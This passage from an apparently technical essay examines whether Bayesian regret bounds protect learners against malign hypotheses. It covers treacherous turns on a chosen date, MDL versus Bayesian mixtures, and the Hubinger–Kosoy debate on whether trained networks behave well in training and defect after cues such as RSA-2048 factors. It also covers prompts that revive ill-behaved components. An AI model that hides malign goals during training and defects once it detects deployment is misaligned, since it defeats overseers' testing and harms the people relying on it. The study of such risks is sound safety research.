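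This requirement usually makes C larger, because settings that match θ only on outdoor pictures no longer count. A designer who knows that some inputs will never occur, such as pictures above a certain brightness, can leave them out of the definition and get a tighter bound.

The bound also includes θ's own loss on the new data, so the learner may do badly on indoor pictures if every setting in the box does. The learner must also keep receiving correct labels and updating its posterior. If training stops and the posterior stays fixed, the proof limits the excess loss on each later prediction but not the total. A learner with seven bits left in its budget could then give the correct label a 1% chance on every later indoor picture, as happened when a thousand outcomes were pending at once.

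Even with constant updating, the bound limits only total regret. If θ predicts every label with near-certainty, 1,100 bits allow 165 predictions that give the correct label a 1% chance, and those errors could all fall on important inputs. The number actually possible depends on the malign-to-true ratio, which here is a ratio of volumes. If settings that match θ throughout training but err on some later cue fill 2¹⁰ times as much of the box as θ's near-copies, about ten bits remain after training, enough for one such error. If they fill 2¹⁰⁰ times as much, 15 are possible.

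Nobody knows these volumes for a real network. Bushnaq lists estimating C as an open problem and suggests the sampling methods already used in singular learning theory. It is also unclear how closely a network's prior resembles a prior over programs. Bushnaq guesses that Bayesian learning over programs could do nearly as well as Bayesian learning over a network's parameters, apart from an added term for describing the network. The converse is probably false in general, since some families of functions can't imitate a computer. It might hold for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when they write out intermediate steps. A proof is difficult because parameters that an imitated program doesn't use can still interfere with that program.

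### Keeping only the best hypothesis

Ordinary training of a large network produces one parameter setting, and users rely on that setting alone, since no one trains such a network by averaging over all its settings. A learner that keeps a single hypothesis can have far worse guarantees than one that averages over many.

The *minimum description length* principle (MDL) chooses the hypothesis with the largest product of prior weight and probability of the data so far. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w). In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) prove that the corresponding bound for MDL is of order 1/w. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's bound is about 69, while MDL's is on the order of 10³⁰.

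Their example shows how the larger total can arise. There are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, and the true one predicts an endless sequence of ones. Each of the other 999 predicts ones until it switches to zeros for good, and one of them switches in each round from the first to the 999th. One version of MDL looks for the best hypothesis separately for each possible next digit. It gives one and zero equal chances in each of those 999 rounds, because there is always a hypothesis that fits all the earlier digits and predicts a zero next.

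A learner that follows only the leading hypothesis can do even worse. If the hypotheses that switch have slightly more prior weight than the true one, with more weight on those that switch earlier, this learner is wrong 999 times in a row, like the learner in the second section that followed one expert at a time. Each false hypothesis is in effect a treacherous turn with its own date. The Bayesian mixture is safer because the hypotheses that are still correct on that date hold at least about half the weight. It therefore never gives the correct digit a probability below about 50%, and its total loss is about 6.9 nats.

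MDL can do much better than its worst case. Poland and Hutter cite proofs that its error falls rapidly when outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the prior weights meet a further condition. But assuming independent draws excludes hypotheses that change their forecasts on a chosen date.

Poland and Hutter also remark that training a neural network with a complexity penalty approximates a search for the MDL hypothesis. If so, realizability gives much less protection than it does in a mixture, because the true hypothesis may be available throughout training without influencing the final network.

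### The argument over gradient descent

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether the guarantees apply to trained neural networks in 2021, in the comments on Michael Cohen's post about the cautious imitator. Cohen's algorithm acts only as far as several of the most probable models agree. Hubinger doubted that anything similar would work for neural networks. He argued that exact Bayesian inference takes so much computation that, with any realistic amount of computing power, people will prefer a local search such as gradient descent. He thought gradient descent more closely resembles picking the single most probable model, and he saw no easy way to get the next most probable ones from it.

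Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Proving this for gradient descent would be hard, but Kosoy saw no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Even if gradient descent finds only the most probable model, repeating the training from different random starting points might produce something like the few most probable models.

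Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that the differences seem to shrink as networks get larger. Suppose each of ten training runs has a 50% chance of producing a malign model. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten models are malign is about one in a thousand, and in every other case at least one honest model can force a query. If whatever makes one model malign affects them all, the chance that all ten are malign is still 50%. The number of runs doesn't show which case applies, and neither does good behaviour in all ten, because malign models also behave well during training.

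Kosoy then suggested training a network to know when to ask. It would practise in a huge variety of artificial environments, drawn from a simplicity prior, and have no access to the real world. A query earns nothing. A forecast earns

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes

where p is the forecast probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1, a perfect forecast earns 0.1. Ignoring ε, one that doubles the probability of some outcome loses 0.8. The network therefore does best to query unless it is confident of being nearly right. Kosoy offered the formula as a sketch that was "probably not quite right".

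Hubinger objected that high reward in training doesn't show that a network is trying to earn that reward, since a malign network would earn it too. Kosoy replied that if a network makes virtually no false predictions in n artificial environments, and the real world is another draw from the same distribution, the chance of failure there is of order 1/n. Testing this way would take a lot of resources, but it wouldn't require finding the rare inputs on which the network fails.

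Hubinger and Kosoy then argued over whether a network can tell training from use. Hubinger gave the example of a model that misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. The trainers can't show it those factors in a test because they don't know them. More generally, a system that reads the internet can work out the date and how closely anyone is watching it. Kosoy replied that this wouldn't help a network that had seen only artificial worlds, because if the real world comes from the same distribution as those worlds, the network has no way to tell that it is real.

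Hubinger doubted that a network trained this way could compete with one trained on real data. Kosoy argued that it could, because any predictor that makes a deliberately false prediction must already contain the knowledge that it is false. A training method powerful enough to produce such a predictor should also be able to produce one that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger replied that a short program can work out a complicated strategy as it runs, so training may find the malign predictor much more easily than the cautious one. Hubinger also argued that almost any goal gives a malign predictor a reason to behave well in training, whereas an honest one has to encode the goal its designers want. Kosoy responded that the goal of predicting or asking, as the formula defines it, isn't complicated.

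By the end, Hubinger accepted that the main difficulty was realizability as Kosoy defined it, and raised a serious doubt about whether the assumption could hold in practice. After a million trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in a new artificial environment is about three in a million. But if the real world has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the distribution that generates those environments, the network could fail there and still pass nearly every test. Kosoy's argument works if the real world is a typical draw, but nobody has shown how to build a generator for which that is true.

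### Subagents inside one network

Cohen suggested in the same discussion that a network capable of doing science would have to propose and compare many models of the world each time it runs, so it might contain something like experts. But training would shape both the candidate models and the rule for choosing between them, and no theorem guarantees that this rule reduces a candidate's influence in proportion to its past losses. The parameters may also stay fixed after training. To prove a regret bound, someone would have to identify the subagents, show that each makes a prediction, and show that the network combines and reweights those predictions by a rule with a known bound, which nobody has done for a large trained network.

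*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), an influential paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, describes one language model as two by writing its distribution over text as a weighted average of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. This is a different group from the one that tested mixtures of agents. A prompt then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 16 times as likely under it as under the well-behaved one. After five sentences the two have about equal weight, and after seven the ill-behaved one has more than 99%.

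Their theorems imply that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it back, provided the components are sufficiently distinguishable. The length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of one over the ill-behaved component's weight. A regret bound wouldn't prevent this, because the ill-behaved component predicts the prompt better. The prompt's author plays the same role as the outside agent that produced a string of bits for its accomplice to predict.

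Writing the distribution this way doesn't show that the network has two corresponding parts. The same distribution can be split into components in many ways, and the theorem requires only that one suitable split exists. This uncertainty doesn't arise in the experiments with mixtures of agents, because the members of each mixture are separate models.

Later work has also studied the whole model as a learner, without assuming anything about its internals. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) studies how a model that predicts the next item in a sequence can help someone make decisions against an adversary. Most such models can use only the last L items. A learner with this limit can keep its average regret per round to order 1/√L against any adversary, and no method improves on that order. Restarting multiplicative weights every L rounds achieves it.

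With 1,000 experts and a memory of 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most about 0.019 per round, but this bound doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. Over a million rounds, the bound on total regret is about 18,600, ten times the bound for a learner that remembers everything. Each restart also restores the full starting weight of an expert already caught lying.
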